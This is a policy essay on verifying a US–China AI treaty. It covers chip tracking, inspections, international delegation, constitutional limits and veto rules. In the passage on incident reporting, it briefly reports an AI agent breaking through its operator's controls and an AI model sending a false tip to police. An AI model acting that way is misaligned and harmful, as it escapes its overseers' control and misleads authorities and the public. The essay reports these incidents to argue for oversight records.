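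Satellites can see the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines of a large AI data center. An H100 chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so a site with 100,000 of them would need about 140 megawatts. But 16 H100s, the MIRI draft's threshold for monitoring, use about as much electricity as 20 American homes, and no satellite would find them.

Scher and Thiergart advise governments to track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centers. Few companies can make advanced chips, whereas a cheater could spread a training run over many small sites. In one method they describe, servers around the world would send signals to a chip, and its response times would show roughly where it was. An owner who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the response, so the chips would need better protection against tampering.

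The United States can also test Chinese models once companies release them. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, reports that its AI center evaluated two in 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Anyone can download these models, so the tests did not depend on Beijing's cooperation. But such tests cannot detect a model that a Chinese laboratory has not released.

| Possible violation | What a government could learn from outside | What it would need someone on site to do |
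| --- | --- | --- |
| A large undeclared data center | Satellites can show construction, cooling and power lines | Confirm that the building contains AI chips |
| A small hidden cluster | Very little without an informant or sales records | Search the building |
| Chips missing from a declared site | Little, unless the chips report their location | Count chips and check cameras |
| A banned training run at a declared site | Power use can show heavy activity but not its purpose | Check logs and connections, or repeat part of the computation |
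| Banned research | Publications, job advertisements and intercepted messages may give hints | Interview researchers and examine code |

Informants could fill some of these gaps. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs to work well for many kinds of violation, although a Chinese engineer who contacted a foreign government would take a far greater risk than an American who called a regulator.

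### Judging the regulator instead of the company

Trager and colleagues took the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) as their model. ICAO auditors check whether a country has adequate aviation laws, enough qualified inspectors, and a working system for licensing airlines and correcting problems. They may visit an airline, but only to see how well the country's regulator supervises it.

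In early 2015, ICAO auditors found that Thailand's regulator had not properly checked airlines before licensing them. Japan and South Korea soon blocked new flights by Thai airlines. ICAO put a red flag next to Thailand's name on its website in June, and in December the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lowered the country's safety rating, which prevented Thai airlines from starting new services to the United States. Thailand created a new regulator and made its airlines qualify again. ICAO removed the flag in 2017, but the FAA did not restore the rating until 2025.

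The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, is not based on a treaty. Officials from its members review one another's laws, then visit to interview regulators, police and some banks. A country with serious weaknesses may go on a public "gray list" with a timetable for fixing them, and foreign banks become more cautious about doing business there. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund paper that gray-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. For the worst cases, such as North Korea, FATF calls on its members to take countermeasures.

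In 2016 FATF gave the United States the lowest possible rating for identifying the owners of shell companies. Partly in response, Congress passed a law in January 2021 that required companies to report their owners. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from the requirement, and FATF could not stop it. A sovereigntist may still resent pressure on Congress from a body the Senate never approved, but Congress and the Treasury made these decisions themselves.

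Neither model transfers easily to an agreement with China. No government wants its own airliners to crash, so ICAO can usually assume that a bad regulator is short of money, staff or skill. In an AI agreement, the government itself might be cheating. An audit could find that China had too few inspectors, but it could miss a secret military project that Beijing kept away from an otherwise excellent regulator.

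Even an honest regulator can lose its partners' trust. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. After the plane's second fatal crash, in March 2019, China grounded it while the FAA was still defending it. The United States grounded it two days later.

### Who would inspect American data centers

The United States would do badly in an ICAO-style audit of its AI oversight today, because no federal agency has the power to license a training run or enter a data center to check one. China might do better, at least formally, since its internet regulator requires companies to register many public AI services before release.

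The obvious American candidate is the AI center at NIST, recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests new models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no statute sets out the center's responsibilities and that neither companies nor other agencies are legally required to act on its findings. The focus areas in a March presentation by NIST (2026) include supporting the adoption of American AI abroad and protecting it from adversaries, but none involves enforcing rules on American companies.

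The center is also small and exposed to political pressure. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the center had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and that it had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. A treaty partner would have good reason to ask whether the center could report a violation that embarrassed the president.

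In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That would make the center harder for a future administration to abolish. But Transformer expects the bill would mostly let the center continue its current work with a little more money.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed stronger powers in July. His office's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) describes a package of bills that includes mandatory testing of the most capable models, led by the National Security Agency (NSA). Under the Secure AI Development Act, a developer would have to give the NSA access to a model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. A developer who refused could face fines of at least $100,000 a day, according to the law firm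 King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). But the NSA could not block the release or order changes.

The bigger weakness for a treaty is that the duty would apply only when a company was about to put a model on the market, after training had finished, so a developer could train a model far above a compute cap and use it internally without triggering the duty.

Warner's data center bill would require sites with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more to disclose their electricity and water use every year, and the government would publish the figures. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a data center just below the threshold could hold almost 18,000 H100s. Those chips could reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 hours, based on the draft's estimate of their speed. The bill would not require operators to report how many AI chips they have or what they use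 them for, and it does not provide for inspections.

It's also unclear who would enforce the disclosure rules. Warner's office says the Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency would be able to fine operators, but King & Spalding read the draft as naming no federal enforcer. The firm thought both bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before this Congress ends.

The Trump administration has moved a little closer to mandatory reporting. In October the president put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Days later, the task force said that developers must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. The task force's statement mentioned no penalties, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident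 reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary guidance from federal agencies on what to do when an AI agent breaks through its operator's controls. The guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs and a reconstruction of what the agent did. Inspectors checking compliance with an AI agreement would want similar records. Hoefer also reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but the company did not detect it until late September and told the police in October. A government that relied on companies' reports could not tell its treaty partners about a violation before the company noticed it.

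If Congress wanted domestic inspectors, the Bureau of Industry and Security would be a better starting point than the NSA. The bureau already enforces the export controls on AI chips and hosts foreign inspectors at chemical plants. CAISI could supply the technical experts. The NSA has more money and expertise than either, but it spies on China, so Beijing would find its reports hard to believe, and the agency would be reluctant to share what it knew.

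### The problem of trusting Beijing's reports

If each country inspected its own data centers, no foreign official would have to enter an American one, which would answer the sovereignty objection. But the United States would then have to rely on Chinese inspectors' reports about Chinese data centers. Senators who would refuse to admit Chinese inspectors are unlikely to believe those reports, so the arrangement would strengthen the objection that China will cheat.

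Governments have lied about treaty violations. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government, which had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, for years blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

The United States would bear more of this risk than China, because American reporters, courts and company employees are more likely to expose a false report. Warner's bill would also make power figures public, and Beijing could compare them with American declarations.

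Even so, reports from an untrustworthy government have some value. If China has submitted a list of every data center in Guizhou, and a satellite image shows a large new building that is not on it, American officials can demand an explanation. Without the list, the image proves nothing. A false report also has to stay consistent with power use, chip sales and whatever informants reveal. Reports help much less with small sites, because there is little evidence to compare them with.

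### Soviet inspectors in Utah

The INF Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled a banned missile, the SS-20, and was still making a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25. Their first stages looked much the same, and satellites could not reliably distinguish the two missiles once they were in their canisters.

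The treaty therefore let each side keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants for as long as 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk, and the Soviets went to the Hercules plant at Magna, near Salt Lake City, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. Both groups watched the plant gates and could check any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. At Votkinsk, the Americans could also open a few missile canisters each year and X-ray missiles leaving the plant.

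The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5. American governments had spent decades demanding inspections that Moscow refused, and Reagan had made "trust, but verify" his motto. The United States accepted Soviet inspectors at the Hercules plant in Magna, Utah, in exchange for placing American inspectors at the Soviet plant in Votkinsk. The Soviet inspectors had no general right to enter the Hercules plant's buildings, and no international body could make decisions that bound the United States. Hercules, a defense contractor that depended on government business, had little reason to refuse the inspectors.

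The United States had also retreated from its own demand for inspections at a much wider range of sites, narrowing the proposal in August 1987 after the Soviet Union began to accept the idea. U.S. intelligence agencies and defense companies did not want Soviet officials visiting their secret facilities.

Gate inspections would suit a chip factory better than a data center. Inspectors could count finished chips as they left the factory, although chips are much easier to hide than SS-20 missiles were. At a data center, they could watch for chips leaving in bulk, but they would miss a trained model sent out over a cable. Stationing thirty inspectors at each of 200 American data centers would also require 6,000 Chinese officials to live in the United States.

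A cheaper arrangement would use domestic inspectors for most visits and let the other side check a sample of their work:

> Each Party will inspect its declared data centers every year and report to the other Party how many AI chips each center contains and how they are connected. Within 14 days of receiving a report, the other Party may have the inspection repeated with up to four of its own officials present. It may do this up to ten times a year. No AI chips may enter or leave the site until the 14 days have passed and any repeat inspection is complete.

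Suppose China had 200 declared data centers and sent false reports about 20 of them. If the United States chose ten reports at random, it would have about a two-in-three chance of picking at least one false report in the first year. If China lied about only one data center, the chance would be 5%, unless the United States had intelligence about where to look. The clause would not help find undeclared data centers.

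In return, up to four Chinese officials could join each of ten inspections a year in the United States. Federal agents would still need a warrant if an American owner refused the inspection. The Chinese officials could not give orders and could only report to Beijing what they saw.

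## Licensing and rule-making by an international body

A foreign official with licensing power can refuse an American company a license himself, whereas one who only reports on the company leaves the American government to decide what to do. A body that can change the rules after ratification raises a similar problem, because senators vote on the compute cap in the treaty without knowing what cap the body will set three years later. In 1946 the United States itself proposed a body with both powers.

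### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the Baruch Plan on June 14, 1946. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech. He proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all nuclear activity dangerous to world security and license the rest. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives. It would also revise the line between dangerous and safe work as science advanced. National atomic agencies would be subordinate to it where necessary.

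Baruch wanted swift punishment for violators, with no veto for the five permanent members of the Security Council. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he said. He dismissed "narrow sovereignty" as a new name for isolationism.

Such a powerful authority would have made inspection easier. If nobody else could legally run a dangerous plant, inspectors who found one would not have to work out what it was for. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, see the same advantage in an international monopoly on advanced AI, which would need less invasive monitoring than other arrangements but might erode national sovereignty.

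American critics worried mostly about secrets and timing. In December 1945, Senator Arthur Vandenberg had protested that Washington might share atomic information before inspections were in place. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working, and would hold back further secrets until the treaty was ratified. Time magazine found that nearly all of the mainstream American press favored the plan. Even the isolationist New York Daily News, which preferred an arms race, thought it was the best plan if there had to be one.

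The Soviet Union objected to the authority's power. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, according to a telegram from Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow. On December 30 the commission adopted a report based on the American plan 10-0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported that Gromyko again objected to losing the veto and said the plan violated the UN Charter. A different voting rule might not have won Soviet support. The University of Maryland's collection of Soviet documents, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

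That vote helps explain why the two countries objected to different things. The Soviet Union could expect to be outvoted in the new authority, while the United States could expect a friendly majority. It could not count on one today, and American sovereigntists now make an argument much like Gromyko's, for example against the International Seabed Authority, which licenses mining in international waters.

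### Whether Congress can give the power away

Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, define international delegation as any case in which at least two countries empower an international body to decide or act. Daugirdas (2013), in *Bradley Book Symposium*, points out that a treaty body can keep obligations current as technology and scientific knowledge change. She adds that the same features that make these bodies useful also raise constitutional questions.

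The first question concerns legislative power, which Article I of the Constitution gives entirely to Congress. The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from giving that power to anyone else, but courts rarely enforce it. The Supreme Court lets federal agencies write binding rules as long as Congress supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012), a Harvard Law Review note, reports that the Court has struck down laws for lacking such a principle in only two cases, both in 1935. The Court has even accepted an instruction to regulate in the "public interest, convenience, or necessity".

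If Congress told an American agency to set training limits that prevent mass casualties, the instruction would easily pass this test. Critics think an international body is different because Congress cannot summon its officials or abolish it. The Harvard note argues instead that courts should treat both kinds of delegation alike, because some global problems cannot be solved without delegating to an international body.

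The Supreme Court has not settled the matter, but in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), six justices upheld a telephone subsidy program in which a private company estimates how much money the fund needs and a federal commission makes the final decision. That reasoning could support an international body that only advised an American agency, but not one with the final say.

The second question is who may exercise federal power. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the president appoints senior federal officers with the Senate's consent. Congress may let the president alone, the courts or the heads of departments appoint junior ones. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court applied the clause to anyone "exercising significant authority pursuant to the laws of the United States". It therefore rejected a federal election commission because congressional leaders had chosen some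 of its members.

John Yoo, a Berkeley law professor who later served in George W. Bush's Justice Department, argued in *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* that the Chemical Weapons Convention violated the Appointments Clause. The convention's inspectors would choose American sites and search them under federal law, but no American official had appointed them or could remove them. Yoo argued that if the clause did not cover people outside the federal government, Congress could evade it by, for example, letting the American Bar Association run courts-martial.

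The Clinton Justice Department replied that the clause applies only to people who already hold a federal government position, and foreign inspectors hold none. Defenders of such delegations could also note that state officials have long helped enforce federal law without a presidential appointment. Yoo responded that state officials use powers their own states gave them and are accountable to American voters.

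He also suggested remedies, such as relying on the owner's consent or excluding inspectors' findings from criminal trials. Congress later met part of his objection by requiring warrants and American authorization in the 1998 act.

His argument is stronger against the MIRI draft. He suggested limiting the clause to people with discretion over the legal rights and duties of private parties. A chemical inspector mainly looks and reports, but a Chinese inspector who refused a training run in Texas would be deciding what an American company may do. The United States could have an American official sign every approval and refusal. But the signature would be a formality if the official had to follow the Chinese inspector's decision, and China would lose its power to stop the run if she did not.

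Curtis Bradley, a scholar of foreign relations law, is less worried than Yoo. As Daugirdas summarizes his view, most of the constitutional problems shrink when one considers how Congress and the courts have handled each delegation. Bradley favors a presumption that courts will not enforce an international body's decisions until Congress acts, which preserves what he calls "the filter of the U.S. democratic process". In Opinio Juris' *Bradley Book Symposium* (2013), the law professor Julian Ku agreed that this approach could handle most international delegations, but not all. Daugirdas replies that Congress may fail to act, leaving the United States in breach.

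Edward Swaine, another law professor, accepts that delegating authority to an international body differs from passing an ordinary law, because no single country controls the body and the commitment is hard to undo. But he argues that such delegations can serve a purpose similar to that of federalism by dispersing power and checking the national government. This would not reassure a sovereigntist, because under federalism American voters, acting through their states, do the checking.

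### What happened to the methyl bromide decisions

The most relevant ruling is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to government agencies. It concerned the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. Member countries had agreed to stop producing methyl bromide, a pesticide used on strawberries and tomatoes, by 2005. They could not settle the exceptions in advance, so the treaty let later meetings approve "critical uses".

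At a meeting in March 2004, the members allowed the United States 8,942 metric tons for 2005, including 7,659 tons of new production, and said that countries should take existing stocks into account. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) permitted all 7,659 tons, although American stocks were probably at least as large as the entire 2005 exemption. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued because it thought the EPA's rule violated the members' decisions.

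The court held that the decisions were not "law" that American courts could enforce. If they were, it reasoned, Congress would have given lawmaking power to an international body, or let other governments help amend a treaty without the president's signature or the Senate's consent. The judges imagined a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel, followed by a meeting that agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. In their view, the meeting would clearly not have changed American law. Other countries could use negotiation, but not federal courts, to press the United States to honor the decisions.

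Cotter (2008) argued that this holding itself violated the separation of powers. The Harvard note also criticized it, because Congress had told the EPA to stay consistent with the protocol. The ruling is narrower than it appears, because the court interpreted a statute to avoid a constitutional question. Judge Harry Edwards stressed that the decisions filled gaps in the treaty and did not interpret its words.

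The case also left open the legal status of the protocol's "adjustments", which tighten the schedule for chemicals the treaty already covers. Adjustments bind members without a new ratification, an arrangement the Senate accepted unanimously in 1988. Congress also included adjustments in its definition of the protocol. A lower compute cap would resemble an adjustment more than an exemption for strawberry growers, so the precedent does not rule out giving it legal force.

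### The approved list and the thirty-day order

In the MIRI draft, the technical body keeps a list of approved training techniques, and training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only those. The United States could veto the removal of a technique. But a new technique would remain banned for these runs until the technical body added it to the list, and China could veto the addition. An American startup that invented a better way to train medical models might therefore need China's agreement to use it in runs above the threshold.

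A list of prohibited techniques would answer this objection, because American companies could use a new method until both governments agreed to ban it. The list would also let developers use a dangerous method before the governments had noticed it or decided whether to ban it.

The head of the technical body could use emergency powers to change the compute cap for thirty days without waiting for either government, but could not use them to change the list. Suppose Congress had made it a crime to exceed "the limits in force under the Agreement", and the head lowered the cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. A company midway through a training run above the new cap could cite the methyl bromide case and argue that Congress meant only the limits that existed when it passed the law. If a judge agreed, the company could keep training, which would put the United States in breach of the agreement.

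The government could instead issue its own rule copying the order. Federal agencies must normally publish a rule at least thirty days before it takes effect, so this one would begin just as the emergency order lapsed. Urgent cases and foreign affairs are exceptions, but it would be safer for Congress to authorize such orders in advance.

### How much power each design gives away

Suppose an agreement caps training at 10^24 FLOP and lets companies train up to the cap without foreign approval. On March 1 a researcher publishes a method for training equally capable models with a tenth of the computation. The cap would have to fall to 10^23 FLOP to be as strict as before. Until it did, a data center with 10,000 H100s could complete a run every 27 hours, and each run would produce a model that previously required 10^25 FLOP.

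The table compares ways of lowering the cap, starting with the one that gives away the least power.

| Design | Who decides whether the lower cap binds American companies | Delay | Runs at the data center before the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice only | The United States, with no duty to act | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| Change needs an act of Congress | Congress | About 13 months, at the pace of the 1998 methyl bromide law | About 350 |
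| Right to opt out within 30 days | The United States, but silence counts as consent | 30 days | 26 |
| American licenses issued to an international standard | The body sets the standard and an American agency applies it | About a day, if the agency has emergency powers | At most 1 |
| Emergency order, as in the MIRI draft | The head of the technical body | None, if American law already enforces such orders | None |

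If the international body can only give advice, the United States gives up no legal power, though a president who ignored a public warning might lose political support. Requiring an act of Congress also keeps the decision in the United States, but Congress would need to pass a new law each time the technology changed. Congress took about thirteen months to amend the Clean Air Act after the Montreal Protocol's 1997 adjustment on methyl bromide. It also tied the American schedule to the protocol as it stood on October 21, 1998, so that later, stricter schedules would not apply automatically.

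If countries have a right to opt out, a new rule applies to the United States unless it opts out. Countries can already depart from an International Civil Aviation Organization standard by notifying the organization. In July 2025 the Trump administration rejected amendments to the World Health Organization's health regulations one day before the deadline. A sovereigntist might accept an opt-out that a president is willing to use. But a president could also let a rule take effect by doing nothing, without asking Congress, and China could opt out of rules too.

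If the United States licensed companies to an international standard, as Trager and colleagues propose, foreign officials would have no part in decisions about particular companies. It would give up more power than under an opt-out, however, because the international body would decide what the licenses must require. If Congress ordered the licensing agency to adopt every future standard, the law would face the doubts raised in the methyl bromide case. Congress could avoid them by allowing but not requiring the agency to adopt new standards. Daugirdas warns that this kind of law strengthens the president at the expense of Congress.

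This design is fast because an American agency would already have the power to suspend licenses, much as the FAA could ground the 737 MAX without waiting for a new law. Congress could give an agency the same power under an agreement in which the international body only gives advice:

> If the technical body finds that a new method has made a training limit unsafe, it may recommend a lower one. Within 72 hours, each Party will either apply the lower limit under its own law for 90 days or explain to the other Parties why it will not. If one Party declines, the others need not apply it. A permanent change binds a Party only after that Party accepts it in writing.

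Congress would have to authorize a Senate-confirmed official, such as the secretary of commerce, to issue the temporary order, and define the danger that would justify it. This would answer both constitutional arguments, because an American officer would make the decision under a standard that Congress had written. Congress could require its approval before the United States accepted a permanent change, so that a president could not make one alone.

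In the example, the data center could still finish two runs in the 72 hours, and a site with 100,000 H100s could finish 26. A president who wanted American companies to stay ahead could also decline every recommendation without breaking the agreement, and the Chinese government could do the same.

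## Voting rules and vetoes

If the United States and China can each decline a lower compute cap, each has a veto over that change. A sovereigntist who fears that other countries will outvote the United States may want the same protection throughout the agreement. But a veto also lets China block things that Americans want, such as an inspection in China. The protection a veto gives depends on what happens when the members cannot agree.

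### Majorities and defaults

The UN Security Council can impose sanctions only if at least nine of its 15 members vote in favor and none of the five permanent members votes against. The United States and China can therefore each block any sanctions.

Votes at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) depend mainly on how much money each country contributes. The United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85 percent, so it is the only country that can block those decisions alone. It can still lose a vote on an ordinary loan, which needs only a majority. An AI body could weight votes by computing power, which would probably give the United States more than half of the votes, but China would be very unlikely to join a body that the United States could control alone.

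In 2010 the IMF's members agreed to give China and other emerging economies a larger share of the votes. American law required Congress to approve the change, and Congress took five years to do so. The old shares stayed in place until 2016, although no American official cast a veto.

Inspection rules show how much the default matters. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member council vote to stop it within 12 hours. The accuser and the accused cannot take part in the vote. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, has the opposite default, so an inspection goes ahead only if 30 of the 51 council members vote for it. China had wanted a two-thirds majority and accepted 30 votes as a compromise.

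If 25 members of the test-ban council voted for an inspection, 6 voted against it and 20 abstained, the inspection would not happen, despite four-to-one support among those who took a side. If the same council used the chemical weapons rule, the inspection would go ahead, because opponents would need 39 votes to stop it. Countries that don't want to offend a great power can abstain under either rule, but under the test-ban rule abstaining helps the accused country.

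Russia used a default of this kind to end a UN investigation in 2017. The investigators had just blamed Syria, Russia's ally, for a sarin attack, and their mandate was about to expire. Russia vetoed the renewal. American negotiators had avoided this problem in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a party to the deal complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. When Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return with a veto, and the sanctions came back in September.

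| Decision | Votes needed | If the votes fall short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UN Security Council: impose sanctions | 9 of 15, with no permanent member against | No sanctions |
| IMF: change voting shares | 85 percent of weighted votes | The old shares stay |
| Chemical Weapons Convention: stop a challenge inspection | 31 of 41 | The inspection goes ahead |
| Test-ban treaty: start an inspection | 30 of 51 | No inspection |
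| MIRI draft: start a challenge inspection | The United States and China | No inspection |
| MIRI draft: approve a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | An American and a Chinese inspector | No training |

### The seat that Washington never took

The United States has already negotiated voting rules to meet its own sovereignty objections. These rules apply in the International Seabed Authority, which the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention created to control mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters.

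In January 1982, President Reagan set six conditions for supporting the convention (Reagan Library 1982). He wanted each country's role in decisions to reflect its interests and financial contributions, and he insisted that no amendment take effect for the United States without the Senate's consent. That April the negotiating conference adopted the text anyway, by 130 votes to 4 with 17 abstentions. Reagan refused to sign. In a July statement, he complained that the decision-making process did not protect American interests and that amendments could bind the country without its approval (Reagan Library 1982). He also objected that the convention forced transfers of private technology, did not assure future miners access, and might give "national liberation movements" a share of the proceeds. He accepted most of the rest of the convention, including its rules on navigation.

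Other countries wanted American participation enough to rewrite the mining rules. The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) removed the mandatory technology transfers and the duty to help fund the Authority's mining company. It also reserved a seat on the 36-member Council for the country that had the largest economy when the convention took effect in November 1994, which was the United States. The United States would keep its claim to the seat even if China's economy became larger.

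The 1994 agreement also divided most of the Council into voting groups called chambers. UNCLOS Debate, a website that collects arguments for and against the convention, traces the idea to the Nixon administration. Three chambers of four members each represent large consumers of the minerals, the biggest investors in seabed mining and major exporters, and a larger one represents developing countries. If consensus fails, most decisions on important matters need two thirds of the votes cast, and a majority in any chamber can block them.

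Ken Adelman, who had campaigned against the convention for Reagan, later concluded that the permanent seat on the Council gave the United States "veto power", as quoted in UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. Accession to the Law of the Sea Convention*. Critics quoted in UNCLOS Debate's *1994 Agreement does not give U.S. a true veto* disagree because developing countries will always have a majority there. The critics are right about ordinary votes, since the United States would sit in the chamber of large consumers and would need two of the other three members to block a decision. China, Japan and Russia have long held seats in that chamber. The United States could also ask friendly countries to block the decision in another chamber.

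Adelman is right about the decisions that require consensus. These include the Council's adoption of mining rules, the sharing of revenue, and amendments to the mining part of the convention. A Finance Committee must also reach consensus before it makes budget recommendations. The five largest contributors have guaranteed places on the committee until the Authority can pay its own administrative costs, so the United States could have blocked spending as well.

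This only partly met Reagan's condition on amendments. An American delegate could block an amendment in the Council, but if the delegate stayed silent, it would bind every member once three quarters had ratified it, even if the Senate had never voted on it.

The agreement protected individual miners by making approval the default. Once the Authority's technical commission recommends a mining plan, the Council has 60 days to reject it, unless it sets a longer period. Rejection takes two thirds of the votes, including a majority in every chamber. If the Council does nothing, the plan counts as approved. Two supporting votes in a four-member chamber would be enough to block the rejection of an American company's application.

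President Clinton sent the Law of the Sea Convention and the 1994 agreement to the Senate that October. The Foreign Relations Committee approved them in 2004 and again in 2007, but the full Senate never voted. By July 2012, 34 Republican senators had announced their opposition, just enough to defeat a treaty. Some opponents had shifted their objections to other parts of the convention, such as the royalties that members must pay on oil from the outer continental shelf. The Heritage Foundation's *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty* argues that the mining provisions were never Reagan's only objection.

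In April 2025, President Trump bypassed the International Seabed Authority with Executive Order 14285, which told federal agencies to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters, under a 1980 American law. *US Administration Targets Deepsea Mining Permits* (Edstrom, 2026) explains that the United States claims the right to license its own companies there. A few weeks before the order, The Metals Company, a Canadian firm with an American subsidiary, had announced that it planned to apply. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, responded that any unilateral mining would violate international law, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

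Since then the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which handles the applications, has moved several of them forward. In June 2026 a second company, Deep Sea Minerals, announced that it had passed an early review (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026). NOAA then certified The Metals Company's exploration application. Two conservation groups sued on September 30, arguing that the agency had withheld documents the public was entitled to (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The Metals Company expects a final decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

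The Authority still has no finished rules for commercial mining. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a pause by the end of July. Under the consensus rule, any one of them with a seat on the Council can hold up the rules. The 1994 agreement includes a provision meant to prevent such deadlock. If a country asks for the rules and the Council has not adopted them within two years, the Council must consider a company's application without them. Nauru, a Pacific island state that sponsors a subsidiary of The Metals Company, made such a request in 2021. The deadline passed in July 2023, but the company applied to the US government instead before anyone had tested the provision.

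Members have also discussed asking an international court about mining outside the convention. The United States has no vote on that request or on the mining rules, while China has a seat on the Council.

### What a two-power veto would block

Nobody could outvote the United States under the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues gave the United States and China a veto each because they think no agreement would work without either of them. The council could add members later, and each new member would also get a veto, so any government on a council of five could block an inspection.

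With only two voters, either both must approve an action or one can approve it alone. The better choice depends on whether the vote concerns rules, inspections, permissions or penalties.

A veto over rules protects American self-government with the smallest drawbacks. If the United States and China disagree about a new limit, the limit the Senate approved stays in force. Better algorithms would gradually make that limit less effective, but the temporary orders described earlier could cover urgent cases.

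But the draft gives this veto to the president, not the Senate. Amendments take effect as soon as the council's members agree, so a president could accept one that no senator had seen. That would fail Reagan's test from January 1982. The agreement should instead bind a country to an amendment only after that country has approved it under its own constitution. This would also help countries such as Japan and Canada, which would have no vote on the council but would otherwise have to follow its amendments.

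A veto over inspections mostly protects whoever has something to hide. If American satellites found an undeclared data center in Guizhou, China could refuse a challenge inspection without breaking the agreement. The Senate accepted a much weaker position for the United States in the Chemical Weapons Convention, where an accused country has no vote at all. An AI agreement could reverse the default:

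> Each Party may call for up to five challenge inspections a year in the territory of any other Party. An inspection takes place unless the United States and China both vote within 12 hours to stop it.

The United States could then no longer block an inspection that China requested, though the warrant procedure and managed access would still apply. As with the draft's own quota, a cheater would know when the year's inspections had run out. Given its position in the test-ban talks, China would probably resist this clause more than the United States would.

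A veto over permissions is the hardest to defend to an American audience. Under the draft, a Chinese inspector could refuse to let an American company train a translation model well below the compute cap. The draft does not limit the grounds for refusal, and the company would have no appeal. The United States could retaliate by refusing a Chinese run, but that would not help the American company. The Seabed Authority's rule for mining plans suggests an alternative:

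> A Party will give the technical body 14 days' notice of any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. During that period, either the United States or China may check that the run will stay within the limits of this Agreement. The run may then begin under a national license, unless both countries have objected.

The notice has to come before training starts because a data center with 10,000 H100s could finish the largest permitted run in little more than a day. This clause would let some dangerous runs go ahead, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Under the draft, an inspector from either country who is worried about a run can simply refuse it. Without that power, the two governments might need a lower cap to be equally safe, which would restrict more American companies.

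A veto over penalties would make the United States and China almost immune from formal punishment. The council could call for sanctions or order a country to give up its AI hardware, but only after finding a violation, and the accused power could block that finding. In practice, such penalties would fall only on other members. If China blocked both an inspection and a finding against it, the United States could only act alone, with measures ranging from trade sanctions to sabotage and airstrikes, the draft's last resort.

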